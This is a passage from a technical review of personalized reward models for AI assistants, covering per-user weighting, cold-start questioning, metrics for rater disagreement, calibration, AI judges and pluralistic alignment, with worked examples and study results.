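Suppose one shared function represents the six users and another represents the four, and a new user has weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on them. The functions' gaps in favor of the long reply are −1 and 3, so the weighted average is 0.6 and the variance is 3.84. Using only the average predicts that the new user picks the long reply 65% of the time, while the adjusted formula predicts 59%. If the weights are the probabilities that the user belongs to each group, the correct figure is 54%, so the adjustment removes about half of the error.

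The formula makes the same adjustment for someone known to have a settled taste that falls between the two functions, even though 65% would be right for that person. It therefore doesn't distinguish uncertainty about a user's tastes from variety in those tastes.

On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 2.7 percentage points with this method, down from 8.4 with a single score. Once the language model has processed a new user's past choices, computing their weights takes less than a millisecond, whereas methods that refit weights for each user take around 100 milliseconds. Lee and colleagues estimate that for a million users, this method would take ten minutes and refitting would take more than a day.

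### Written profiles

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, replace the vector with text. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model reads a prompt and two replies, guesses which one the user chose and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong guess. Half of all random guesses would survive this, so it repeats the process on ten random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some of the user's other choices.
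2. The language model turns the surviving explanations into a short description of the user.
3. With that description in hand, the method selects the past choices that are most useful as examples.

A language model acting as the judge then reads the description and examples before predicting the user's next choice. Developers can move this text from one model to another, and users could read and correct it, which they can't do with a vector.

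The tests used real people from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from anonymous models. On PRISM, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, examples of the user's past choices improved accuracy, but the description of the user did not. Accuracy was 54.4% with no information about the user, 53.8% with the description alone, 57.8% with the examples alone and 57.0% with both.

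Ryan and colleagues also compared the descriptions with PRISM participants' written accounts of what they wanted from a language model. A judge model found a strong match 56% of the time when the description and the account came from the same person, and 46% to 47% when they came from different people. Most of the descriptions' apparent accuracy therefore comes from statements that would fit many users.

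### Smaller gains with real people

The next table compares personal reward models with a single score in the same test.

| Test | Users | Past choices per user | One score | Personal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries chosen by length (Chen and colleagues) | Simulated | 10 | 55.4% | 91.6% |
| PersonalLLM (Lee and colleagues) | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| Reddit TL;DR (Lee and colleagues) | 20 real | 50 | 60.4% | 62.4% |
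| PRISM (Lee and colleagues) | 623 real | About 10 | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| PRISM (Ryan and colleagues) | 378 real | Usually 5 to 15 | 63.5% | 64.0% |
| Chatbot Arena (Ryan and colleagues) | 89 real | Usually 5 to 15 | 71.5% | 72.2% |

The personal model in the last two rows is a fine-tuned reward model that also takes the written description as input. Its gains are well within the margin of error. The largest gain in the table for real people is two percentage points.

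Earlier personal methods often did worse than a single score. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the original variational method did worse on all three datasets. The prototype method, which had done very well when length decided every choice, reached 60.6% on summaries judged by real annotators, compared with 60.4% for a single score. Ryan and colleagues found that a fine-tuned single-score model beat every existing personal method they tried on both datasets. Their test favored the single-score model, because it trained on many comparisons that the researchers had filtered out of the data for the personal methods. But developers face the same trade-off in practice, since they can always train a shared score on everybody's data.

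Part of the explanation may be that real people's choices are hard for any model to predict. In the small study mentioned earlier, ten people repeated their choices 68% of the time. If that rate is typical, even a model that knew each user's tendencies perfectly would be right only 68% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the inconsistency is concentrated in a few pairs or spread over all of them. Real raters may also have less varied tastes than simulated ones. Chen and colleagues point out that many public datasets come from raters who followed strict guidelines, which makes their choices more alike.

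Barreto and colleagues' theory fits these results. When everyone has the same preferences, a personal model needs more data to match the accuracy of a shared one, because it has more to learn and the extra learning doesn't help. It can do better only when users differ enough to outweigh this disadvantage.

### The first reply to a new user

A new user has made no choices, so the assistant has to start from some shared score. Chen and colleagues suggest giving the newcomer the average position of all the training users. With reward features, averaging the users' weights gives exactly the average reward, because the score is a weighted sum:

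$$\frac1N\sum_{u} r(x,y,u) = \sum_i \bar w_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

In the running example, the average weight on length is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 3 = 0.6, so a new user would get the long reply. With a Bradley-Terry score fitted to the ten users' pooled choices, a new user would get the short one. The developer therefore has to decide which shared score to use for new users, and the average is meaningful only if the sizes of different people's weights can be compared.

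Asking a newcomer one question can raise the average reward considerably. Suppose the newcomer is equally likely to be any of the ten users and chooses noisily, as a Bradley-Terry model assumes. Without asking anything, the assistant does best by giving the long reply, for an average reward of 1.2. Suppose instead that it first shows the newcomer both replies to a similar question and asks which is better. If they pick the short one, there is a 96% chance that they are one of the six users who prefer short replies, and the assistant should switch to those. If they pick the long one, there is a 70% chance that they are one of the four who prefer long replies. Following the answer yields an average reward of 1.58, which is more than half of the way from 1.2 to the 1.8 that the assistant could achieve if it knew who was asking.

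Asking about a pair on which everyone agrees reveals nothing about the user. Poddar and colleagues choose the pairs whose answers should provide the most information about $z$. In simulated robot tasks, this halved the number of questions needed for the same performance.

Answers to one question can also predict answers to others. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example: people who want detailed explanations often value worked examples too. The paper's system learns such correlations from the complete profiles of earlier users, then uses them to pick informative questions for a new user and predict the preferences it didn't ask about. Even a simple version based on linear regression did much better than a system trained by reinforcement learning to handle the whole conversation.

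*Agentic-Priors* (2026) describes a method for developers who have no earlier users to learn from. A language model reads the available information about a new user and proposes a starting distribution for the weights, which the user's choices then update. The language model's guess may be a stereotype, and if the starting distribution is narrow, correcting it will take many choices.

### Demographic labels

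Age, gender or nationality is a poor substitute for a user's past choices. It helps predict what a user prefers only to the extent that tastes differ between groups, and even when they differ a lot, the prediction is wrong for many people. Suppose 60% of older users and 30% of younger ones prefer long replies, and the two groups are the same size. Giving everyone short replies would be wrong for 45% of users, and giving long replies to the older group and short ones to the younger group would still be wrong for 35%.

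Ryan and colleagues directly compared ways of predicting users' choices on PRISM, whose participants reported their demographic details. They gave Llama models of three sizes either no information about the user, the user's demographic details, or material drawn from the user's past choices.

| Model size | No information | Demographics | Past choices (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 51.7% | 55.0% | 52.2% |
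| 8 billion parameters | 52.8% | 54.1% | 55.2% |
| 70 billion parameters | 54.4% | 53.9% | 57.8% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Results from the largest model support the researchers' conclusion that past choices are more useful than demographics, but demographics worked better for the smallest model. The last column reports whichever version of the method did best. With the largest model, the written description alone did no better than demographics.

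This experiment measures what a language model can infer from labels, and the labels may contain more information than that. A reward model trained on data that includes demographic details might find real group differences that the language models missed. It would still give a reply the same score for two people with the same details, even though such people can disagree. In Ali and colleagues' toxicity ratings, for example, agreement within each demographic group was low.

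### Whose choices to collect

A personal reward model can serve new users well only if its shared part reflects people like them. Barreto and colleagues show how this depends on the number of raters. With $m$ raters who each make $n$ choices, the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population is at most about proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac1m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}.$$

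Here $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the error among one rater's choices, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average error across raters. More choices from the same people reduce only the first part. For example, if $V_{\text{within}}$ is 0.2 and $V_{\text{between}}$ is 0.05, the quantity is more than three times as large for 20 raters who make 50 choices each as for 1,000 raters who make one each. Anthropic's early data, with its few prolific workers, was closer to the first arrangement. But one choice per rater gives very little information about that rater's own weights, so developers of personal models need several choices from each of many people.

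Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, proposed in October 2026 a way to decide which people to ask. They assume that a language model has already predicted every person's choice on every pair from a description of that person, and that the developer can afford to replace only some of the predictions with real choices. For each person $i$, $U_i$ is one minus the average squared error of the labels. The method tries to maximize

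$$J = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i + 0.5)^{\rho}}{\rho}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is higher for people the developer has decided to prioritize. For instance, the developer of an educational assistant might give more weight to students who prefer guiding questions to quick answers. The parameter $\rho$ controls how much more an improvement counts for people whom the predictions currently serve badly. When $\rho = 1$, an improvement counts equally for everyone. When $\rho = -5$, the same improvement counts about 1.6 times as much for someone with $U = 0.75$ as for someone with $U = 0.85$.

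The developer can't observe these errors before asking, so three other language models estimate them. If the original prediction is $\hat p$ and the other models' average is $\hat\mu$, the expected squared error is

$$s = \hat\mu(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\hat\mu)\hat p^2.$$

Suppose the first model gives a 90% probability that Tom will choose the short reply. If the others give 40%, $s$ is 0.49, and asking Tom looks worthwhile. If they also give 90%, $s$ is only 0.09. The method repeatedly picks the question with the largest estimated gain in $J$ and updates that person's $U_i$. Ding and colleagues prove that this step-by-step procedure finds the best set of questions for the estimated objective.

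In tests of the method on synthetic personas from four regions, 20% of the comparisons had real labels (here, the dataset's own). A policy trained on the mixture achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement from training on a full set of real labels, compared with 50% to 59% for the best competing method.

The priorities had a large effect on the data. Doubling the weight of a chosen tenth of the personas, with $\rho = 1$, sent them more than a third of the questions and raised their $U$ by 9 to 10 percentage points, but left everyone else somewhat worse off. Lowering $\rho$ to −5 reduced both the gain and the loss. But the priorities had little effect on the trained policies. In the two regions where the researchers compared four settings of the priorities, each measure of how well the policy predicted choices varied by at most 0.13 points. Choosing questions by this method instead of at random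 made a difference of at least 0.37 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from finding the wrong predictions rather than from deciding whose to fix first.

Thirteen human raters also ranked some of the policies' replies, and on average they ranked this method about as high as training on all the real labels. However, they judged which replies would suit the personas, not which ones they liked themselves.

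The method also depends on the language models making different mistakes. If all four wrongly predict with 90% probability that Tom wants the short reply, he will appear well served, and the developer will spend the budget on somebody else.

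## How representations of disagreement are tested

A developer who says that a reward model represents disagreement could mean that it predicts what each user will choose, matches how a population splits, or identifies the questions that divide people. A model can do one of these well and another badly, so each needs its own test.

### Matching the measure to the claim

| Claim | Data needed | Measure | Ideal result for the ten users |
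|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts individuals | Choices by identified users, kept out of training | Share of choices predicted correctly, compared with a single-score model | Short for the six, long for the four |
| Matches a population | Several people's choices on the same pair | Distance between predicted and observed shares | 60% short, 40% long |
| Detects contested pairs | Several people's choices on pairs that divide them and pairs that don't | AUROC, or the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement | Ranks this pair as more contested than one on which all ten agree |

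A common distance between shares is total variation,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|,$$

where $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are the predicted and observed shares for answer $y$. With two replies, this is just the gap between the predicted and observed share for either one. The Brier score adds up squared differences instead. The log score heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no probability to an answer people chose.

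Accuracy against the majority's choice supports none of the three claims. In the running example, a model that predicts 99% for the short reply counts as correct although it is 39 points off, while a model that predicts 49% counts as wrong although it is only 11 points off. Majority accuracy also can't show whether a model predicts Tom's preference correctly, because the majority label leaves out his choice. Nor can it show whether a model detects contested pairs, because a model that assigns the same confidence to every pair can still get a perfect score.

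Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, found the same problem in practice. They trained models to grade the severity of cyberbullying in 9,553 Instagram comments, each rated by five people. All five raters agreed on the grade for only 4.1% of the comments. Of 11 systems, the best five scored between 0.68 and 0.70 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement with the majority that gives each grade equal weight. One of those five learned from majority labels, and another, otherwise identical, learned from the share of raters who chose each grade. Their macro-F1 scores were 0.685 and 0.696 respectively, but their Brier scores were 0.294 and 0.155 (lower is better).

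Claims about an assistant's answers need other evidence. To show that an assistant presents the range of reasonable views, Wu and Bodhwani would measure how many of the views people hold appear in its answer. They would also measure how many of the views it presents are ones that people actually hold. Using only the first measure would reward an assistant for inventing extra views.

### Errors that cancel out

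A model can predict a population's overall preferences correctly while being wrong about each group in it. Wu and Bodhwani give an invented example with two groups of equal size. In one group, 80% of people prefer option $A$, and in the other, 20% do. A model that swaps these two figures still predicts a 50/50 split overall, so its distance from the population is zero, but its distance from each group is 0.6. If an assistant used this model to give each group its predicted favorite, 80% of people would get the option they like less.

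The example is hypothetical, but groups in real data can have similar totals and still disagree about particular items. Bisharat and colleagues examined EPIC, a dataset of irony judgments that records each rater's gender. Men called 32% of items ironic and women 30%, yet the majority of men and the majority of women gave opposite answers on 26% of items. Training on everyone's vote shares improved the match with both groups slightly, compared with a majority-trained model whose probabilities the researchers had adjusted afterwards. The model still matched women's answers less well than men's, and the gap did not narrow. A model that makes one prediction per item cannot fit two groups that disagree about it. (Some of the gap may also be sampling error, which is larger for a group with fewer or more varied ratings.)

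A prediction can also be a small distance from people's actual answers and still leave out an opinion. Suppose people split 70/20/10 among three answers and a model predicts 70/30/0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model gives zero probability to an answer that one person in ten gave. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking rare answers separately.

For a model told to predict a particular group $g$, they suggest comparing its distance from that group's real answers before and after the instruction:

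$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_g, P_H^g).$$

Here $P_0$ is the model's default prediction, $P_g$ is its prediction after it is told about the group, and $P_H^g$ is the group's real distribution. Suppose 60% of older users prefer long replies and the model predicts 50% by default. When told that the user is older, it predicts 90%. The prediction moves in the right direction, but the model has learned a stereotype that overstates the preference, so the error grows from 10 points to 30 and $\Delta_g$ is −0.2. The model should also keep its predictions unchanged on questions where the groups agree.

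### The people behind the test data

Three datasets show how much the collection method determines what a developer can test.

| Dataset | Who judged | Amount | How they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | 8,011 conversations, 68,371 scored replies | Slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" |
| Community Alignment | People in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319 comparisons | Choice of preferred reply |
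| Personalized RewardBench | Five annotators and a final checker | 2,830 pairs, each for a different user | Scores from 1 to 5 on four criteria |

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked each participant to have six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider that recorded a number from 1 to 100 without displaying it. These ratings capture strength of preference, though Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they are noisier than choices. Each rating is linked to the participant's anonymous ID and detailed profile.

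PRISM therefore suits tests of how well a model predicts an individual's preferences. It is of little use for measuring how a population splits on a given pair, because participants wrote their own prompts and so rarely judged the same replies. The researchers also told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so that length would not sway the ratings. This limit removes most of what Ida and Tom disagree about. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, so the small gains of personal reward models on PRISM may be partly due to its short replies.

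Community Alignment is better suited to measuring what share of people prefer each reply, since at least ten people judged the same replies for more than 2,500 prompts. It was designed to fix a different problem, that the replies people choose between are often too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries. They chose between replies to everyday prompts, and the replies contrasted either secular with traditional values or self-expression with economic and physical security. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their replies were almost all secular and favored self-expression, a profile that fitted only 41% of people's preferences.

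If a grieving person wants a reply that draws on their faith but every option is secular, they cannot show that preference by choosing. On average, a set of four replies sampled from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help. Asking a model to write four replies "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%, and Community Alignment uses replies generated this way. Because these replies were written to differ, its shares probably overstate how often people disagree about an assistant's usual replies.

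*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a more artificial test, built from real users' questions, past posts and lists of what each user needed from an answer. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote one reply that met those needs and another that deliberately avoided them. Annotators then scored the replies for accuracy, relevance, helpfulness and fit with the user's needs. On fit, the replies written to meet the needs averaged about 4.9 out of 5, and the others about 1.5. The benchmark tests whether a model can work out and apply a person's needs. It doesn't test whether the model can predict that person's choices, because no user chose between the two replies.

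### What a high score on Personalized RewardBench predicts

Ma and colleagues reported accuracy separately for questions about the arts, lifestyle and society.

| Model | Information about the user | Accuracy across the three topics |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only how often common function words appear | None | 61–65% |
| InternLM2 7B, the best single-score model | None | 66–75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 72–76% |
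| Gemini 3 Flash | Past posts and the list of needs | 98–99% |

The best current model scored 75.94%, more than 20 points below what is possible with the list of needs. But it did so without any information about the user, so the score isn't evidence of personalization. Ma and colleagues explain that many users' needs overlap with what makes advice good for anyone. The losing replies were also slightly worse in general, with average helpfulness scores of 4.3 to 4.6, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the winners. And Gemini 3 Flash wrote both replies, which may have given it an advantage.

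Comparing the same model with and without the user's history is more informative. Adding raw past posts to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Having a separate model first turn the posts into a list of likely needs reversed this loss and often made the reward models more accurate than they were without the history. Among reward models fine-tuned for personalization, adding a summary of the user improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons when the base model had 8 billion parameters, but results were mixed with 3 billion. The benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods that normally learn from a user's earlier choices.

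They then tested whether reward models that score well on the benchmark lead to better replies. They used six single-score reward models to improve a small language model, either by picking the best of 16 replies or by supplying the reward for reinforcement learning. Another language model judged how well the replies met each user's needs.

Across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the replies was 0.26 when the reward models picked replies and 0.37 when they were used for reinforcement learning. The correlations for two earlier personal benchmarks were between 0.03 and 0.14. Six models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' description of their benchmark as a faithful predictor. Ranking six models at random would give a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. InternLM2 7B came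 first in all three rankings, but InternLM2 1.8B, which had the lowest accuracy, came second for the quality of the replies under both methods. Ma and colleagues ran reinforcement learning without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and two of the six reward models made the language model worse than it had been before.

### Five votes are a small sample

As with reward ensembles, even a perfect model appears to make errors when only a few people vote on each pair. If a large population splits 60/40 in favor of the short reply, a majority of five sampled voters will prefer the long one 32% of the time. In those cases, a model that predicts the population's split exactly is marked wrong about the majority.

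Developers can estimate this unavoidable error by simulation and compare a model's score with it. Bisharat and colleagues estimated a Brier score of 0.069 for their comments, so the majority-trained model's 0.294 is 0.225 worse than the best achievable score.

Small samples also limit tests of detection, because chance affects whether a few raters disagree. Suppose half of all pairs split people 60/40 and half split them 90/10, and a developer calls a pair contested if any of five raters dissents. Even a detector that scored every pair by its true split would have an AUROC of only about 0.78. Some of the modest scores for detecting contested pairs, such as the 0.648 on HelpSteer2, may therefore reflect noisy labels as well as weak models.

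The number of raters needed depends on the measure. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) used a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained models on the vote shares of smaller samples of raters, then tested them against the vote shares of all 100. Training on all 100 raters gave better results than training on majority labels, and the table shows how much of that improvement each sample size achieved.

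| Raters per item in training | Matching the vote shares | Ranking items by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Matching the shares depends mostly on the most popular answer, which a few raters can estimate well. Ranking items by disagreement also depends on how many people chose the less popular answers, and a small sample often misses them. The same pattern appeared in a dataset of judgments about whether chatbot conversations were safe. The thresholds may differ for preference data, but MultiPref's four raters per pair are far below every threshold at which ranking became reliable.

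### Training on vote shares or adjusting afterwards

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, argue that when people legitimately disagree, their vote shares are the correct training target. They compared training on shares with training on majority labels for sentence pairs, politeness ratings and ambiguous images. Training on shares raised accuracy from 52% to 55% on the sentence pairs and left it statistically unchanged on the other two. It also reduced the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the raters' shares on all three. They report an average reduction of 32%, but the reductions calculated from their results for each dataset are 32% for images, 16% for politeness and 13% for sentence pairs.

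Majority-trained models are often overconfident, so some of that gain might come just from making their predictions less extreme. Bisharat and colleagues tested this by adjusting a finished model in steps. The simplest adjustment, temperature scaling, divides all the model's scores by the same number.

| Model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.182 |
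| With a more flexible adjustment fitted to majority labels | 0.164 |
| With a 12-parameter adjustment fitted to vote shares | 0.144 |
| Trained on vote shares, then given the same 12-parameter adjustment | 0.137 |
| Perfect model (simulated) | 0.069 |

Training on vote shares beat adjusting the model afterwards by only 0.007. Most of the improvement came from correcting overconfidence, which doesn't require vote shares. Even the 12-parameter adjustment worked almost as well when the researchers fitted it to one randomly chosen rating per comment, because it learns from the whole dataset. On EPIC and on a dataset of abuse directed at chatbots, temperature scaling again provided most of the gain, and training on shares added a little more.

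Adjusting a model after training helps it match a population, but does much less to identify contested items. For a pair of replies, temperature scaling changes the predicted probability from $\sigma(\Delta)$ to $\sigma(\Delta/T)$, where $\Delta$ is the score gap. If a majority-trained model scores the short reply 4 points higher, it predicts that 98% of people will prefer it. Dividing the gap by 10 lowers this to 60%, which is right for the ten users. But it also lowers the prediction to 60% for every other pair with a gap of 4, including pairs where everyone agrees. Scaling keeps the pairs in the same order from most to least certain, so the AUROC for detecting contested pairs doesn't change.

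Similarly, Kohli found that reducing the model's confidence by the same amount on every item improved its match with the raters but not its ranking of items by disagreement. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement stayed between 0.45 and 0.49, while training on 100 raters' vote shares raised it to 0.64. In the cyberbullying study, the correlation was about 0.12 whether the model learned from majority labels or vote shares, and its uncertainty detected contested comments with an AUROC of only 0.54. Part of the difference may be that the cyberbullying study had just five votes per comment for training and testing.

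When votes are scarce, it may be better to train on individual votes than on vote shares. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained image classifiers on one randomly drawn vote per image, redrawn on each pass through the data. On average, this gives the same training objective as using the shares. With five votes per image, the method reduced the loss against the full set of human votes from 0.586 to 0.560. The gains were largest for images whose five votes least resembled the full set, which suggests that models trained on shares fit the quirks of small samples. With all the votes, the two methods did equally well. The researchers ran each small-sample test only five times, so the individual differences are uncertain, but all 12 comparisons favored single votes.

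All four studies concern classification, where people sort items into a few fixed categories. Their results may not apply to reward models, which have to score replies that were not in their training data. On MultiPref, for example, training a Bradley-Terry model on every rater's choice did not help Zhang and colleagues detect contested pairs.

### AI judges on contested pairs

Developers often use a language model instead of human raters to decide which of two replies is better. Zhang and colleagues tested one such judge, which could declare a tie, on pairs that humans had already rated.

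| Human ratings | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| No one rejects the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Raters disagree | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Most raters call a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. It named one much less often when most people saw no difference, so it could recognize replies of similar quality but not replies that divide people. On HelpSteer2, it was somewhat less likely to name a winner when people disagreed.

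This biases comparisons between assistants. When raters disagreed about whether complying with a risky MultiPref request was better than refusing, the judge chose the reply that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For ambiguous requests, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to replies that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to replies that asked what the user meant. A developer who relied on these scores would conclude that asking Tom how much detail he wants makes an assistant worse.

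Newer tests compare AI judges with individual raters. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of answers, then scored each AI judge against all 600 verdicts from five of them. In 63% of the cases where two people disagreed, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. Majority labels would have hidden these differences. But the study dropped the sixth person for agreeing least with the others, even though the test was meant to preserve disagreement.

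Comparisons between AI judges and people can also mislead. Suppose a judge always picks the short reply in the running example. It agrees with the majority label every time, while two randomly chosen users agree with each other only 47% of the time, so the judge looks far better than a person. A fair comparison scores users against the majority label too, which gives 60% agreement. The judge still scores higher, but only because it ignores the minority. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that this kind of mismatch made AI judges appear to equal or surpass people on contested items. With matched comparisons, people did better overall on all three benchmarks.

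There is some evidence that models can be less certain where people disagree. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models and three human annotators answered questions about court opinions and could reply "Unknown/Hard to Say". The less the annotators agreed, the less certain the models were. The MultiPref test had a different result, but its judge could also decline to pick a winner, so that option does not explain the difference. The two tests also used different tasks and models.

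Using several AI judges does not reproduce a range of human opinion. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people react to advertising in chatbot replies, combined the verdicts of eight judges by majority vote. The panel predicted human preferences less accurately than one 8-billion-parameter model trained on such preferences. More judges add little information if they tend to make the same mistakes.

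## What the assistant should say when users differ

Suppose Ida and Tom each ask an assistant, "Is this poem good?" Ida loves the poem and Tom finds it sentimental, and perhaps neither is mistaken. The assistant could give them both the same verdict, or tell Ida that the poem is good and Tom that it isn't. It could also describe what readers disagree about, pick a verdict at random, weighted by how many readers hold it, or ask what the user wants from a poem.

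### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways for a model to reflect a variety of views, and later research has largely kept its terms.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable, on this definition, if the evidence favors it without settling the matter, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The window for a question $x$ is the set

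$$W(x) = \{\,y : y \text{ is a reasonable answer to } x\,\}.$$

An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole set of reasonable answers, either separately or combined in one reply. If a user asks about a poem, it might explain that some readers admire the plain language and others find the ending sentimental. If the question has a verifiable answer, such as how many lines the poem has, the assistant should give only that answer.

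Steerable pluralism means that a model can answer in a way that is consistent with a stated perspective, such as a school of criticism. A user could ask what a modernist would think of a poem and get a modernist's answer.

Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population $G$ does:

$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x).$$

If 60% of readers like the poem, the model calls it good in 60% of conversations.

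Each aim has difficulties. Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and including too many presents weak views as equal to strong ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. Steerable pluralism requires a decision about which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as a nationality invites stereotypes. A distributional model repeats common opinions often even when they are harmful, and the developer must choose which population it represents. Readers of poetry magazines, for example, would probably split differently over a poem than the general public would. The main uses that Sorensen and colleagues give for distributional pluralism are simulating a population and trying out a survey before putting it to people. Those uses need the whole spread of answers, but someone who asks about a poem once gets only one answer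 drawn from it.

Researchers disagree about whether personalization is a form of steerable pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as one, because the developer steers the model toward one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a separate question, since predicting Ida's taste accurately doesn't show that a model represents anyone else's. The distinction also matters to users. Someone who asks for a modernist's opinion knows that other opinions exist, but if Ida's assistant has quietly learned to praise the poems she likes, she may never find out that other readers dislike them.

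### The options for the ten users

We can compare the options numerically using the running example. The six users who prefer the short reply value it at 1, and the four who prefer the long reply value it at 3. Each group values the other reply at 0. A user counts as satisfied if they get the reply they prefer.

| What the assistant does | Average value | Users satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Short reply for everyone | 0.6 | 60% |
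| Long reply for everyone | 1.2 | 40% |
| Short reply 60% of the time, long reply 40% | 0.84 | 52% |
| Reply matched to the user, right 64% of the time | 1.15 | 64% |
| Reply matched to the user, always right | 1.8 | 100% |

Sampling in proportion to the population scores lower than the long default on average value and lower than the short default on satisfaction, because a random mix always scores between the options it mixes. It does give all users the reply they prefer some of the time. Tom gets a long reply 40% of the time, whereas the short default would never give him one, but he can't predict which he will get.

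Matching the reply to the user has the highest ceiling, but it depends on guessing correctly. If the assistant identifies both types of user with probability $q$, the average value is $1.8q$. That exceeds the 1.2 from giving everyone the long reply only if

$$q > \tfrac{1.2}{1.8} = \tfrac23.$$

An assistant that guesses right 64% of the time would satisfy more users than either default but produce less value than the long one, because a wrong guess reduces value by 3 for one of the four users and by only 1 for one of the six.

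A more careful assistant would take those losses into account and give the short reply only when the chance that the user is one of the six is above 75%, the point where the two replies have equal expected value. If its guesses are right 64% of the time, a user who looks like one of the six has a 73% chance of being one, so the assistant would still give the long reply. With accurate probabilities, this rule would never do worse on average than always giving the long reply.

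Asking avoids the guess but takes some of the user's time. If the question lowers the value by $c$ for every user and users answer truthfully, the average value is $1.8 - c$, so asking is better than defaulting to the long reply when $c$ is below 0.6. The four users who want the long reply lose $c$ and gain nothing, since they would have received that reply by default.

In this example, the equivalent of offering a range of views would be a two-line answer followed by the details. Suppose the six value that at 0.8, because they can stop reading after the two lines, and the four value it at 2.5. The average is then 1.48, which is higher than the average for either default, and the assistant doesn't need to know who is asking. Some disagreements about length may therefore arise partly because raters have to choose between two finished replies, neither of which is well laid out.

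When users disagree about whether a poem is good, the assistant cannot satisfy them all by changing the layout of its answer. It has more reason to ask what the poem is for than it would if they disagreed about the length of an answer. The user may be choosing a reading for a wedding or deciding whether to submit the poem to a magazine, and the right verdict can differ between those cases even for a single reader.

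### What knowing the user is worth

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimate how much users gain from tailored replies. They fit a version of the Bradley-Terry model, in which users can reject both replies, to 115,396 votes from Arena, the comparison website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A reply's value to a user depends on its accuracy, as scored by an AI judge, thirteen features of its style, and which language model wrote it, and each user has their own weights for these factors. They estimate how the weights vary across the population, but not the weights of any particular voter.

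Users' tastes varied a good deal. A user with average tastes prefers a reply with a table to an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but 42% of users prefer the reply without the table. Almost half of users dislike emoji. Only 9% prefer shorter replies, all else equal, so Ida's side, which is a majority in the running example, would be a small minority on Arena.

Fradkin and colleagues then simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from these estimates. For each of 4,916 prompts, a selector chose among replies from ten language models. The baseline always used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average value. A selector given the prompt and the average user's tastes had a predicted win rate of 54% against the baseline, and one also given the individual user's tastes reached 65%. Adding the individual user's tastes accounted for 69% of the total gain in value, even though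 the chosen replies came from models with lower benchmark scores on average.

Telling a single model what the user likes takes less compute than generating ten replies and showing one. The researchers turned each simulated user's strongest tastes into at most four plain instructions, such as to answer concisely, and added them to Gemini's prompt. On a subset of 100 prompts, replies steered this way won 68% of the time, compared with 65% for choosing among ten models. Choosing among steered and unsteered replies from six models won 77% of the time. Judged by the average user's tastes, the steered replies won only 49% of the time, so the gain came from fitting the individual user rather than from better replies in general.

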